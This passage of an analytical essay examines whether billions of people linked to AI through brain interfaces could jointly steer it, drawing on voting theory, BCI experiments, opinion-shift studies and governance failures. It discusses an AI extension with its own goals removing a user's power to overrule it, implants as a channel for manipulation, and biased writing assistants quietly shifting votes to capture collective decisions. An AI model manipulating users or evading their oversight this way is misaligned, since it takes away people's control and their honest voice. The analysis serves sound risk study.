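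Correlations between pairs of models can also hide the most dangerous failures, in which all the models are wrong at once. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use three AI models that are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. In one case, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and these four patterns are equally likely, so all three fail together a quarter of the time. In another case, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely patterns, so the three never all fail together. Comparing the models two at a time would not reveal any difference between these cases.

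Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. On 17 of 330 math problems, or about 5%, all 67 models tested were wrong. A vote can only pick an answer that at least one model gave, so no voting rule could have got these 17 right. Even a calculation that accounted for every correlation between pairs of models predicted less than half as many joint failures.

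Similar failures occur in professional work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on real patients' cases, and in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong option. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery. The cases were deliberately unusual, so they don't show how often AI systems agree on the wrong treatment for ordinary patients.

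### Do people copy the errors?

All these figures are for AI models voting without people. People with AI extensions could notice and ignore bad advice, which would make their errors less correlated than the models'.

The closest test of this is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which used questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

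Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the AI models, but also towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear sign that people had picked up the models' errors.

This is mildly reassuring, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its "after" forecasts also began in early 2023, when people had been using ChatGPT for only a few months. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best model's forecasts, so they had little reason to defer to it. Members of an augmented population would have more reason to defer, because they would often be voting on matters that their AI extensions understood better than they did.

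### What happened when researchers linked brains

Musk might answer that a brain interface could connect people directly to one another, as well as give them advice. Researchers have tried such connections on a very small scale.

Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, linked 15 healthy adults in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. One person, the receiver, had to decide whether to rotate a falling block so that it would fill a gap, but couldn't see the gap. The other two, the senders, could see the whole screen. The game worked like this:

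1. Each sender looked at one of two flashing lights, one for "rotate" and one for "don't rotate". Electrodes on the scalp picked up which light it was.
2. A computer sent the answers over the internet to a magnetic coil on the receiver's head. A pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash meant "rotate", and a weaker pulse meant "don't".
3. The receiver made a choice by looking at a flashing light too.
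4. The senders saw the result and could send a correction, and the receiver chose again.

Each group played 16 rounds and got 81% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The software falsified one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 rounds. The receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender, using only the flashes in their heads and the results of the game.

The experiment is impressive engineering, but it is hardly evidence that linked people judge better. Anyone who could see the whole screen could have worked out the answer alone and told the receiver faster by speaking. The experiment showed that a yes or no could pass from one brain to another, but it did not show that three brains could solve a problem too hard for one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that each exchange carried only one bit of information from each sender and required a disproportionate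 amount of equipment.

Implants can carry signals without a coil and flashing lights, but the animal experiments are simple too. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes one in which researchers recorded motor cortex activity from a rat doing one of two tasks, then stimulated a second rat's brain so that it would do the same task. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a more recent review, still gives BrainNet as its example of several people making a decision through linked brains.

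### Using brain signals to weight votes

Better evidence supports a different use of brain interfaces, in which people decide separately and a computer estimates how much to trust each person.

*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) tested ten people on two tasks designed in consultation with the UK Ministry of Defence. In one, participants watched a video of a walk down a dark corridor, where figures appeared in doorways for a quarter of a second. In the other, a figure slowly approached a guard post at night. Participants pressed a button to show whether the figure was wearing a helmet or a cap, then rated their confidence. Individually, they were right about 80% of the time in the corridor and 86% at the guard post.

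Brain activity just before a correct answer differed slightly from activity before a wrong one. The researchers combined this signal with each person's response time and stated confidence to estimate the chance that the answer was right, and gave more weight to answers with a higher chance. Suppose Ana says "helmet" and has an estimated 90% chance of being right, while Ben and Carla say "cap" and have an estimated 60% chance each. If their errors are independent, Ana's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for a helmet, and the other two answers give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for a cap. A helmet is then four times as likely as a cap, so the group should choose "helmet", although a simple majority vote would choose "cap".

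Weighted groups of two to eight people were significantly more accurate than groups of the same size that used majority voting. In the corridor task, they were also more accurate than groups weighted only by response time and stated confidence, so the brain signals improved accuracy. The signals helped less in the guard post task, where the improvement was not significant for some group sizes. Part of the advantage over majority voting came from ties, which weights can usually break but a majority vote settles by chance. An earlier experiment, *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, also had ten participants, who matched visual patterns. Its weighted groups nearly always beat majority voting too.

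But each participant in the helmet experiment worked alone, and the researchers later calculated what every possible group of two to ten would have decided. Another of these studies, *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, mentions that people who communicate freely sometimes decide worse than their best member would alone, especially when short of time. Calculating the group decisions afterwards avoided this problem, but it also means that the most successful brain-interface groups so far consisted of people with no link to one another.

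Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that groups using earlier systems, which tried to read decisions directly from brain signals, did much worse than groups of the same size who pressed buttons and took a majority vote. This was because the interfaces misread people's decisions, while the buttons almost never did. The result matters for Musk's hope of getting people's will out of their heads faster.

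### What people lose by seeing one another's answers

Faster links would also let people see what everyone else thought before they made up their own minds. The best-known experiment on this is in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts about Switzerland such as its population density. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the other students' answers on some questions, only the average on others, and nothing on the rest.

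When students could see what the others thought, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole didn't get closer to the truth.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, so that their average is 30. After seeing the average, each moves halfway towards it, to 20, 25 and 45. The average is still 30, so the group's estimate is no more accurate, but the range has shrunk from 50 to 25. An AI that used the range to measure uncertainty would therefore act more boldly on the same estimate.

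The students saw numbers but not reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion is useless. If Carla had explained that she once worked on the census, Ana and Ben might have had good grounds to move towards her estimate. The groups were also small, and nobody knows whether billions of people who saw each other's views in real time would behave the same way.

A designer could still have members record their own judgments before they saw anyone else's or asked their AI extensions, and could give different members advice from models that fail on different questions. Both precautions would work against Musk's aim of bringing people closer together, at least until the members had voted.

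### Questions without a right answer

All of these experiments scored people or AI models on questions with an answer that the researchers treated as right, such as whether a block fits a gap or what Switzerland's population density is. Some questions about AI can be scored this way too, such as whether a power grid system is safe. But nobody can look up whether AI should work on medicine, energy or space.

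Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to such a choice unless one of the options is correct. List makes a similar point about the French Assembly of 1789. On some views, no answer to whether a stable regime was desirable is true independently of what people wanted. If the world's people split evenly among Ana's, Ben's and Carla's rankings of the research goals, majority preferences would form a cycle however many people voted.

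Some philosophers think questions about goals do have right answers. If so, the theorem could apply, but only if people were right about them more often than not. If people were usually wrong, a larger population would be more reliably wrong. Nobody could test whether people were usually right without already knowing the answers.

A population could try to answer the two kinds of question separately. It could use a large, independent vote to judge whether the grid system was safe, since more voters might make that judgment more accurate, and another method to decide what counted as a benefit. This would be a version of the premise-based rule, so the AI might still deploy a system that most people opposed.

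Brain signals wouldn't settle the questions about goals either. In the helmet experiment, the researchers could link brain activity to correct answers because they knew what each figure was wearing. They have no known correct answers about the purpose of AI. An interface might detect how sure Ana was that medicine should come first, but weighting votes by certainty would give fanatics the most weight.

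## Whether people steer their AI extensions or are steered by them

Every theorem so far takes the members' judgments as given. If Ana thinks the power grid system is safe, the aggregation rule counts her as a yes, whatever led her to think so. But if her AI extension gave her that opinion, a rule that follows her judgment is following the AI's.

### The cortex, the limbic system and a third layer

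Musk expects people to stay in charge of an AI much more intelligent than they are, and he bases this on how two parts of the brain work together. The limbic system is a group of brain structures involved in emotions and basic drives, and the cortex is the outer layer that does most of the thinking and planning. In the 2017 interview for Wait But Why, Musk said that a closely linked AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he argued that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's drives, for instance by working out how to get food or sex. In the same way, he said, AI could be a third layer that serves the other two, with humans as its "source of will".

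Musk thinks the link has to be fast for this to work. In his view, people who type with two thumbs are so slow that an AI would go ahead without them, and the more separate the AI remains, the more likely it is to turn on them. By 2024 he was saying that, for an AI, communicating with people at their present speed would be like talking to a tree.

Musk is right that the smarter part of a system doesn't always set its goals. But the blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, objects that the two parts of the brain aren't much like a smarter system and a weaker one pursuing different goals. Ana's cortex and limbic system developed together and share one body, so neither gains by getting rid of the other. Her AI extension would run on a company's computers and could carry on without her. If it had goals of its own, it would have a reason to remove her power to overrule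 it. So niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI's goals already match the person's. Musk himself said that AI might serve the limbic system "in a benign scenario", but his comparison doesn't explain how to bring that scenario about.

Another of niplav's objections is that merging with an AI only makes interaction with it faster. A person at a keyboard can already supervise an AI in nearly all the ways a person with an implant could, only more slowly. If an implant made Ana twice as good at supervising her AI, she would lose that advantage as soon as the AI became twice as capable. An implant that can write to the brain also gives a hostile AI a new way to manipulate its user. People have a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, but none resisting it through their neurons. Fortune (2022) published a similar warning that superintelligent machines could just as easily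 use two-way implants to control humans.

Niplav sees some uses for implants. For example, a person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice a bad plan sooner. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on interfaces for AI safety about one and a half times as highly as before, but still preferred other approaches.

Urban had raised a related doubt in 2017, when he pointed out to Musk that computers would think far faster than people even if people had whole-brain interfaces. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. His answer is fair if a slow connection is what keeps people from steering AI.

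### How fast people can express what they want

Measurements of human behavior suggest that the connection between people and their AI extensions is not the main limit on steering. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews almost a century of experiments and estimates that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An expert typist hits about ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typing carries about 10 bits a second.

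People don't take in information much faster when they don't have to move. In a competition where players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, a record holder took in the cube at about 12 bits per second. The record for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards is equivalent to about 18 bits per second.

The table converts typing and speaking speeds to bits in the same way, at five characters per word and one bit per character. The figures for Neuralink come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and those for the other two implants from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

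| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant, with 25% of words wrong | 78 | at most 6.5 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| BrainGate, attempted finger movements, with 1.6% of words wrong | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's target for its speech trial | 140 | 12 |

Implants have done better at moving a cursor. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives Noland Arbaugh's record in July 2024 as 9.51 bits per second, and Tesla North reports that another participant passed 10 within a week. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. Matching that rate is a great gain for someone who can't move their hands, but it doesn't bring them level with AI.

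Some estimates of human speed are higher. One study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured English conversation at only 13, because listeners can predict much of what comes next. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement. This exception doesn't help Musk much, because he wants people to steer AI deliberately.

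In 2024 Musk guessed that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years. At one bit per character, that would be 200,000 words a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that he could use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second.

Voting needs very little bandwidth because a yes or no carries at most one bit. Ana could cast her vote on the power grid by hand in a fraction of a second, but it might take her a month to work out whether the system is safe.

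### Who finishes the thought

An interface can pick up much more than a person means to express. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* page reports that the company's implant exceeded 200 bits per second in its own benchmark, but cautions that this rate may not carry over to other uses. Boxuan Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) distinguishes what a device can record from what a person would stand by. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are reading it, or because it is one of several they might say. A classifier may also detect a preference before the person is willing to express it as their position. Jiang leaves open whether people form plans faster than their behavior shows, but argues that they still have to select and confirm what the device decodes.

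The interface must therefore either wait for Ana to confirm each message, which limits it to how fast she decides, or have an AI guess what she means, in which case the extra speed comes from the AI.

Some people are enthusiastic about being steered by their AI extensions. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes an imagined morning in 2027 with a headband from Conduit, a company that is building AI to turn brain signals into text. Bashkansky looks at some plots and feels confused by the labels, and the headband's AI turns this into a request to relabel them. The AI fills in the gaps by predicting what Bashkansky might say, based on patterns in language and in Bashkansky's own speech, much as satellite navigation in a city uses a map to make up for a noisy signal. It sends a message after each ten-second chunk without asking first.

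This seems fine for plots, because a user who gets the wrong labels can see the mistake and ask again. Votes are different. Imagine that 80% of people like Ana support the power grid system, and that the headband's signal correctly shows whether someone supports it 60% of the time. If Ana's signal points to opposition, the odds that she supports the system are:

(0.8 × 0.4) : (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 : 0.12, or 8 to 3

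The AI's best guess is therefore that she supports it, and it will guess the same about everyone else in her group, whatever their signals show. These guesses are right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the signal alone, so the AI has made the headband more accurate. But it has also turned 80% support into 100% by counting every dissenter as a supporter.

### When the writing assistant has an opinion

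An AI can influence what people think without reading or writing brain signals. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, and were also more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they held that opinion.

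Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about public issues while an AI offered biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, on which one might expect people to have firm views.

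Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice that their own views had changed. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, didn't help.

These researchers biased the AI on purpose, so their results show what a provider could do, not what ordinary assistants are doing now. They also surveyed people after a single writing task, which reveals little about how those people would vote months later. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides some evidence that an AI's influence can outlast its help. People who did a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI kept making its errors when they did the task without it. But an AI extension would be there all the time, so its influence wouldn't have to last long without it.

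People also change their judgments when an AI openly disagrees with them. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. If evenly split voters switched sides that often when an AI disagreed with them, the AI's side would win by about 66% to 34%. People probably hold their political views more firmly than their views about faces, but the AI in this experiment gave no argument for its answer.

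### More confident, more extreme and more alike

Ordinary AI models can also change how people's opinions come across. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

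About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. It also made them seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. All three models had similar effects. These were smaller but still clear when the model only improved or rewrote the person's own paragraph.

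Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their opinions seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that this might happen, the warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the problem either. Training the AI further reduced the distortions that people objected to, but people then accepted its text less often, so a company competing for users would have little reason to offer the more faithful version.

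These results show how opinions look to readers, and don't show that the writers changed their minds. They would still matter if AI extensions reported people's views to the collective. The weighted votes in the helmet experiment, for instance, relied partly on people's stated confidence. Röttger and colleagues found that AI raised the apparent confidence of unconfident writers by 18 points and of confident ones by less than 3. An AI extension that did this would hide the differences in confidence that the weights depend on.

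AI writing assistance could also affect how members influence one another. In further tests with 8,798 readers, AI-assisted writers were trusted more, and AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more.

### What a 3% shift decides

Suppose one provider's AI moves 3% of all members, or 240 million people in a population of eight billion, from no to yes on some question. If 48.5% would otherwise have voted yes, 51.5% now do. With majority voting, a shift of this size changes the result of every vote in which support would otherwise have been between 47% and 50%. If the provider can push in either direction, it can change the result whenever support would otherwise have been between 47% and 53%.

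If real support on 10,000 questions were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the provider could decide about 600 of them. If support were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, because people mostly vote on questions that divide them, it could decide about 3,000. A higher threshold doesn't reduce the provider's influence. With a two-thirds rule, it could decide the votes in which support is between about 64% and 70%.

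Moving 3% of people across the middle of an opinion scale takes a small shift compared with the effects in the experiments. If views on a scale from 1 to 5 are normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 1.25, an average shift of 0.09 points is enough. That is less than a fifth of the half-point shift that Particle.news reports. A provider that served only half the population would have to move 6% of its users, which would take an average shift of about 0.19 points.

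The shift matters because it goes in one direction. If the same 240 million people changed their minds independently, each equally likely to go either way, the typical net effect would be about 15,000 votes, or 0.0002% of the total. A rival provider might push the other way, but the two pushes might not be equally strong.

Premise-based voting gives the provider more chances to change the collective's decision. Suppose the collective votes separately on whether an AI system meets each of ten conditions, and deploys it only if a majority votes yes on all ten. Suppose also that the yes votes on each condition are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. The provider can then block deployment by changing the votes of 3% of people on any condition with less than 53% support. The chance that at least one condition has so little support is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, compared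 with 6% if there were only one condition.

### Why a fair rule can't detect it

Capture means that a minority or an outside party gains lasting control of the collective's decisions through its procedure or inputs. Moving 3% of people once isn't capture, but a provider that could do it on every close question would have lasting power that no other member had, and would have it before anyone counted a vote. It could use that power to protect itself, for example in a vote on whether to inspect its AI.

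No aggregation rule, however fair, can detect whether a person's AI extension steered their judgment. Suppose in one world Ana reads the engineers' reports and decides that the system is safe. In another, her AI extension leads her to the same view by leaving out the reports that would have worried her. Ben's and Carla's judgments don't change. The rule receives the same judgments in both worlds, so it gives the same output.

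The conditions that make a rule fair also prevent it from correcting the problem. Universal domain requires the rule to accept any consistent views, even those a company produced. Giving less weight to that company's users would violate anonymity and penalize users who had reached their views on their own. Rules under which nobody can gain by lying don't help either, because Ana is telling the truth about what she believes. Reading her judgment directly from her brain would only confirm that she believes it.

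Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards the company's interests, and that bias could also enter by accident. The count would be the same in either case. They suggest certifying AI advisers, as some countries do financial advisers, and requiring them to justify each recommendation in detail.

Researchers could also test for the influence with an experiment outside the vote, by having randomly chosen members use a different AI, or none, and comparing their votes with everyone else's. Two groups of about 4,400 people each, a tiny share of billions, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. But someone would need the authority to run the trial, and enough people would have to be willing to give up their usual AI extension for long enough for its influence to wear off.

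### When AI helps people think for themselves

An AI that changes a small share of people's minds can also correct a majority's mistake. Suppose the power grid system is safe, but 51% of people believe a rumor that it isn't. If an AI shows people the test results and 3% of the population change their minds, a 52% majority now judges correctly that the system is safe. People who learn something from an AI still control it, just as Ana still controls her life after asking a doctor for advice.

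AI might also help people apply the values they already have. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a moral adviser that would work out what a person's stated values imply, or warn them when they are too tired to judge well. In another proposal, an AI asks probing questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the person to find the answer. An assistant like this would give Ana more control over her decisions.

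The experiment by Röttger and colleagues offers some support for this view. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Readers also found the AI-assisted paragraphs much more informative. Someone who struggles to put a view into words may be better represented with AI's help, although the writers judged the text without knowing how readers would take it.

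Observers can't easily tell whether an AI has informed people or steered them, since either can shift 3% of the vote. Most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the biased suggestions were reasonable, so a person's own approval isn't a reliable test. A better test is whether the AI showed people the evidence on both sides and let them check it. If the AI had advised people on the safety of a power grid, investigators could also compare what it said with the test results. They would have no such results to use if it had persuaded people that AI should work on space instead of medicine.

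## How shared control has worked and been captured in practice

No augmented population exists yet, but large groups of people have already steered a single system. They have played chess against a world champion, guided a character through a video game and voted on what financial software should do. These people typed or clicked instead of using implants, and none of the systems was as powerful as an advanced AI. But each group needed a decision procedure, which someone had to write before the first vote.

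### The World Team against Kasparov

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player of the time, began an online game, hosted by Microsoft, against anyone who wanted to join the World Team. Kasparov moved one day and the team moved the next, playing whichever move got the most votes. A moderator commented on the game, and four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move. One of the coaches, Irina Krush, recalls in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that Microsoft's public relations company recruited her, and that Kasparov had apparently suggested using junior players, which would have given him some say in who advised his opponents.

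The World Team played very well but lost after 62 moves over four months. Kasparov called the game "the most complex in chess history". The organizers had added the coaches because an earlier internet crowd lost easily to another champion, Anatoly Karpov, in 1996.

The good moves came from a small part of the crowd. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that three million people visited the site and about 5,000 voted. Of the voters, 90% to 95% saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest also used an online forum, where 10 to 20 regulars did most of the serious analysis. Krush collected their ideas in a branching file of moves and replies, which kept people from repeating one another's work and gave voters an argument they could check. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes by tiny margins.

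| World Team's move | Winner's share | Runner-up's share | Who recommended the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43% | 35% | Krush, against the other three coaches |
| 26 | 42.61% | 42.14% | Krush, against the other three coaches |
| 36 | 37.69% | 37.11% | Krush, while the other three split between two moves |
| 51 | 39% | 34% | another coach, against Krush |
| 58 | 49% | 44% | two coaches, while Krush's advice arrived late |

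With 5,000 voters, the margin at move 26 was about 24 votes. At move 36 the forum believed the runner-up would lose the game. A quarter of the voters chose neither of the top two moves, and if one in forty of them had switched to the runner-up, it would have won the vote.

The game is weak evidence that thousands of independent judgments can match an expert's. Most voters were choosing whom to trust, and for 41 moves in a row they trusted a 15-year-old who had read the analysis. It is better evidence that a crowd can find good advice and act on it for months. But the World Team had the advantage of a shared goal and rules that defined success, which people steering AI would lack.

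### Who counted the votes

At move 51, Krush's recommendation lost the vote for the first time in months. Someone on the forum claimed to have stuffed the ballot box, and Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later, a player named Martin Sims proved it was possible by producing 5% of the vote by himself for a move that gave away the queen. The margin at move 51 had also been five percentage points, so one person could have created it.

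At move 58, an email problem delayed Krush's advice until Microsoft's staff had gone home, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose. The frustrated team wanted to resign, but the ballot didn't allow it, so at move 59 it voted to give away its queen. Microsoft canceled the result because of ballot stuffing and played a different move. Marko and Haworth call this "a supreme irony". Marko had been the team's volunteer coordinator and was not neutral, but the complaint is fair because Microsoft had accepted the disputed vote at move 51, and at move 59 it threw out the honest votes along with the false ones.

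According to later computer analysis, none of these votes decided the game. The World Team could still have drawn after move 51, and by move 58 both leading choices lost. The fatal mistake came at move 54, when the voters followed Krush's recommendation instead of another coach's move that would have saved them. Trusting one good adviser had worked for most of the game, but it also led the team to adopt her mistake.

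The disputes still did damage, because people who had analyzed the game for hours a day no longer knew whether their votes counted. Microsoft had published no rules of play, and only Microsoft could inspect the ballots. The team also discussed the game on an open forum, which Kasparov said afterwards he had read during play. A population that discussed its plans for AI in public would likewise reveal them to its opponents, but keeping the plans secret would make it harder for members to check the reasoning.

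### Anarchy and democracy in Pokémon

In February 2014 an anonymous Australian programmer connected the game *Pokémon Red* to a chat room on Twitch, a live video website. Anyone in the chat could type a button command, and at first the game carried out every one. More than a million people took part over the next two weeks, with a peak of about 121,000 at once.

This was close to separate control of a single body, and the character, Red, walked in circles or kept opening the same menu. Some areas had ledges that Red could jump down but not climb back up. Suppose he has to take 20 steps along a ledge and one command in ten is "down", from saboteurs or confused players. The chance that he gets across is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. If the players vote on each step instead, the tenth who choose "down" lose every vote.

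The video also reached viewers late, so they often reacted to a position Red had already left. A faster link would have fixed the delay but wouldn't have stopped the saboteurs.

The Washburn Review's *For democracy or anarchy, Twitch will play Pokemon* reports that the programmer introduced "democracy" mode after the crowd had spent more than 24 hours stuck in one place. The game now collected commands for a short period and carried out only the most popular one. PRI (2014) gives the period as 10 seconds and MCV's *When Twitch Played Pokémon* as 30, and it may have changed over time. Many players were furious that somebody had changed the rules without asking them. They protested by voting for "start9", which opened the menu nine times and halted the game.

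The programmer then let the players choose between democracy and the old mode, which he called anarchy. Kotaku Australia points out that this created two voting systems, one for Red's moves and one for the mode. According to Twinfinite, switching to democracy took 80% of the mode votes and switching back only 50%. The Christian Science Monitor's *120K gamers play 'TwitchPlaysPokemon' together* instead reports 75% in both directions. Under either rule, if 60% of players had consistently wanted democracy, the game would have stayed in whichever mode it started in, so the result would have depended on the starting point, as with Barbera and Jackson's self-stable rules.

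According to FEE, players chose anarchy for ordinary play, because it was faster and more fun, and democracy for puzzles and important battles. They finished the game on March 1, after a little more than 16 days. The players worked out for themselves when they needed joint control, which gives some support to Altman's idea of leaving people free within limits that they set together. But nobody ran the same game without democracy mode, so we can't tell how much the mode helped.

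The programmer had also picked a forgiving game, in which it is hard not to make progress eventually. Even so, some errors were permanent. On February 23 the players accidentally released a dozen of their Pokémon, which deleted them from the game. People sharing control of an AI that ran a power grid or released a microbe would have many more chances to make permanent mistakes.

Voting on the mode didn't give the players control of the system either, because they could choose between modes only when the programmer offered them. For the next game, he made democracy start automatically every hour, and for the one after that he initially left it out.

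### How Steem's users lost their blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly under shared rules. People who hold its tokens, or digital coins, can often vote on changes to its software. Some groups have gone further and formed decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which software manages shared money and carries out the token holders' decisions. DAOs may be the closest existing model of joint control over AI, because a successful vote can change what a machine does without any official having to carry it out.

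Steem was a blockchain for a social network that paid people for popular posts. Its token holders elected a small group of "witnesses", who ran the system and decided which software updates to accept. Votes counted in proportion to the tokens behind them. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that people had to lock up their tokens to vote, and could then withdraw them only in weekly installments (in its example, 13 tokens at one a week). This should have favored people with a long-term interest in Steem.

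In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, acquired a large block of tokens. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts it at 30% of the total supply, which is a majority if fewer than 60% of all tokens are used to vote. The witnesses responded by changing the software so that Sun couldn't vote with his tokens. They did this without holding a general vote, and from Sun's point of view they had frozen property he had paid for.

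Sun then got help from several cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold tokens for their customers. The exchanges locked up customers' tokens and used them to vote for his candidates, who replaced the elected witnesses. Most of those customers had deposited their tokens to trade or store them, and had never said how they wanted to vote. Locking up the tokens also mainly burdened the customers, so this safeguard didn't restrain the exchanges as it would have an ordinary voter.

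The voting rule made the takeover easier because each holder could vote for up to 30 witnesses with the full weight of their tokens. If 51 tokens back one list of 20 candidates and 49 back another, every candidate on the first list gets 51 votes, and that list wins all 20 seats. If each token had counted for only one candidate, the minority could have kept some seats.

Many users responded by copying the blockchain and moving to the copy, which they named Hive. It kept the posts and most of the balances but left out the tokens that Sun had acquired. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists this as an example of forking, in which people who can't agree on a blockchain's future split it in two. The threat of a fork limits what a buyer can gain, because users may abandon the system after the purchase.

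Leaving would protect an augmented population less well. People could copy a collective's voting software and perhaps even its AI, but not the city's power grid or the ocean. Those who left would still be affected by what the original AI did. They might also need the old provider's permission to use their implants with a new system.

An exchange that holds someone's coins, like a company that runs someone's AI extension, can act in that person's name, and no one can tell from the vote count alone whether the person agreed. The exchanges didn't have to persuade anyone, unlike a provider that sways 3% of its users with biased advice.

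### Borrowing a majority

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost its funds in 2022 to an attacker who briefly held a majority of the votes. The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, so people can borrow huge sums without owning much. The attacker used the borrowed money to gain voting power, approved a proposal that handed over the project's funds, repaid the loan and kept the rest.

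The software followed its rules. It treated voting power as a sign of a stake in the project, but this voter's stake lasted for only one transaction. Brief control was enough because nobody could reverse the payment. The attacker didn't gain lasting control, so this isn't capture in the full sense.

Counting only tokens that people had held for some time would have stopped this attack. A long enough delay between the deciding vote and the payment would also have stopped it, provided someone had the power to cancel the payment. Speed therefore adds risk. If billions of people could vote by implant in a millisecond and their AI acted at once, a hacker who controlled enough AI extensions for that millisecond could do something irreversible before anyone noticed.

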